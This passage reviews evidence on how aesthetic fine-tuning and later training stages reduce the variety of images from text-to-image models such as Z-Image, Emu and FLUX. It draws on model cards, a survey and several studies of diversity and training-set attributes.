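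*Z-Image* (2025), a report on an open image generator, states that the main aim of fine-tuning on carefully selected images is to narrow the range of pictures towards a consistent, high-quality look. The developers try to protect rare subjects and art styles by including them more often in training batches. They also merge several fine-tuned versions of the model, each with slightly different strengths.

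A copy of the model card, *Z-Image-Turbo*, rates diversity as high after pre-training, medium after fine-tuning, and low after reinforcement learning and a further stage that makes the model faster. Visual quality rises from medium to very high over the same stages. These ratings are the developers' labels rather than measurements, and Tongyi-MAI's *Z-Image* page rates the fine-tuned model's diversity as high rather than medium. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, likewise says that longer fine-tuning makes pictures sharper but more conventional.

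Direct measurements are rare. The closest is a comparison by Daras and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on the best images gave less varied pictures than their own method. Emu's gains on sketches and cartoons suggest that a fine-tuned model can still produce different styles when asked, but nobody measured how much pictures from the same prompt vary for Emu or Alchemist. Startsev and colleagues released the weights of all five models they fine-tuned on Alchemist, so anyone could measure the change in variety by making fifty pictures per prompt before and after fine-tuning.

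Comparisons between older and newer models suggest that newer ones produce less varied pictures by default, but the difference could have many causes. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) used 13 models released between 2022 and 2025 to make training pictures for image-recognition programs. When the prompt was only a category name, newer models generally produced worse training sets. In a related test, programs trained on pictures from a single source had to locate objects in real photographs. They scored 20.2 after training on real photographs, 11.9 with pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 6.5 with FLUX.1-dev and 3.1 with Qwen-Image.

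When given detailed captions written from real photographs, the newer models generated pictures that resembled a wider range of real ones, so they could draw more variety than they did by default. Fine texture stayed poor even with those captions, which means lost variety explains only part of the decline. Newer models are also usually trained on long captions, so a bare category name may be an unusual prompt for them. The study can't separate these causes from aesthetic tuning.

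Teotia and colleagues provide the best evidence on how a training set affects the variety of pictures a model draws by default. They trained a version of Meta's model on a public set of 12 million captioned images and scored attributes the same way in the training images and the model's output. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85. If a rating filter removes most of the dim or black-and-white photographs of a subject, the model will therefore probably draw that subject in bright colour unless the prompt says otherwise. However, the model seldom drew flying birds unless the prompt asked for them, even though they were fairly common in the training images. Restoring the images a filter removed may not always bring their attributes back into the default output.
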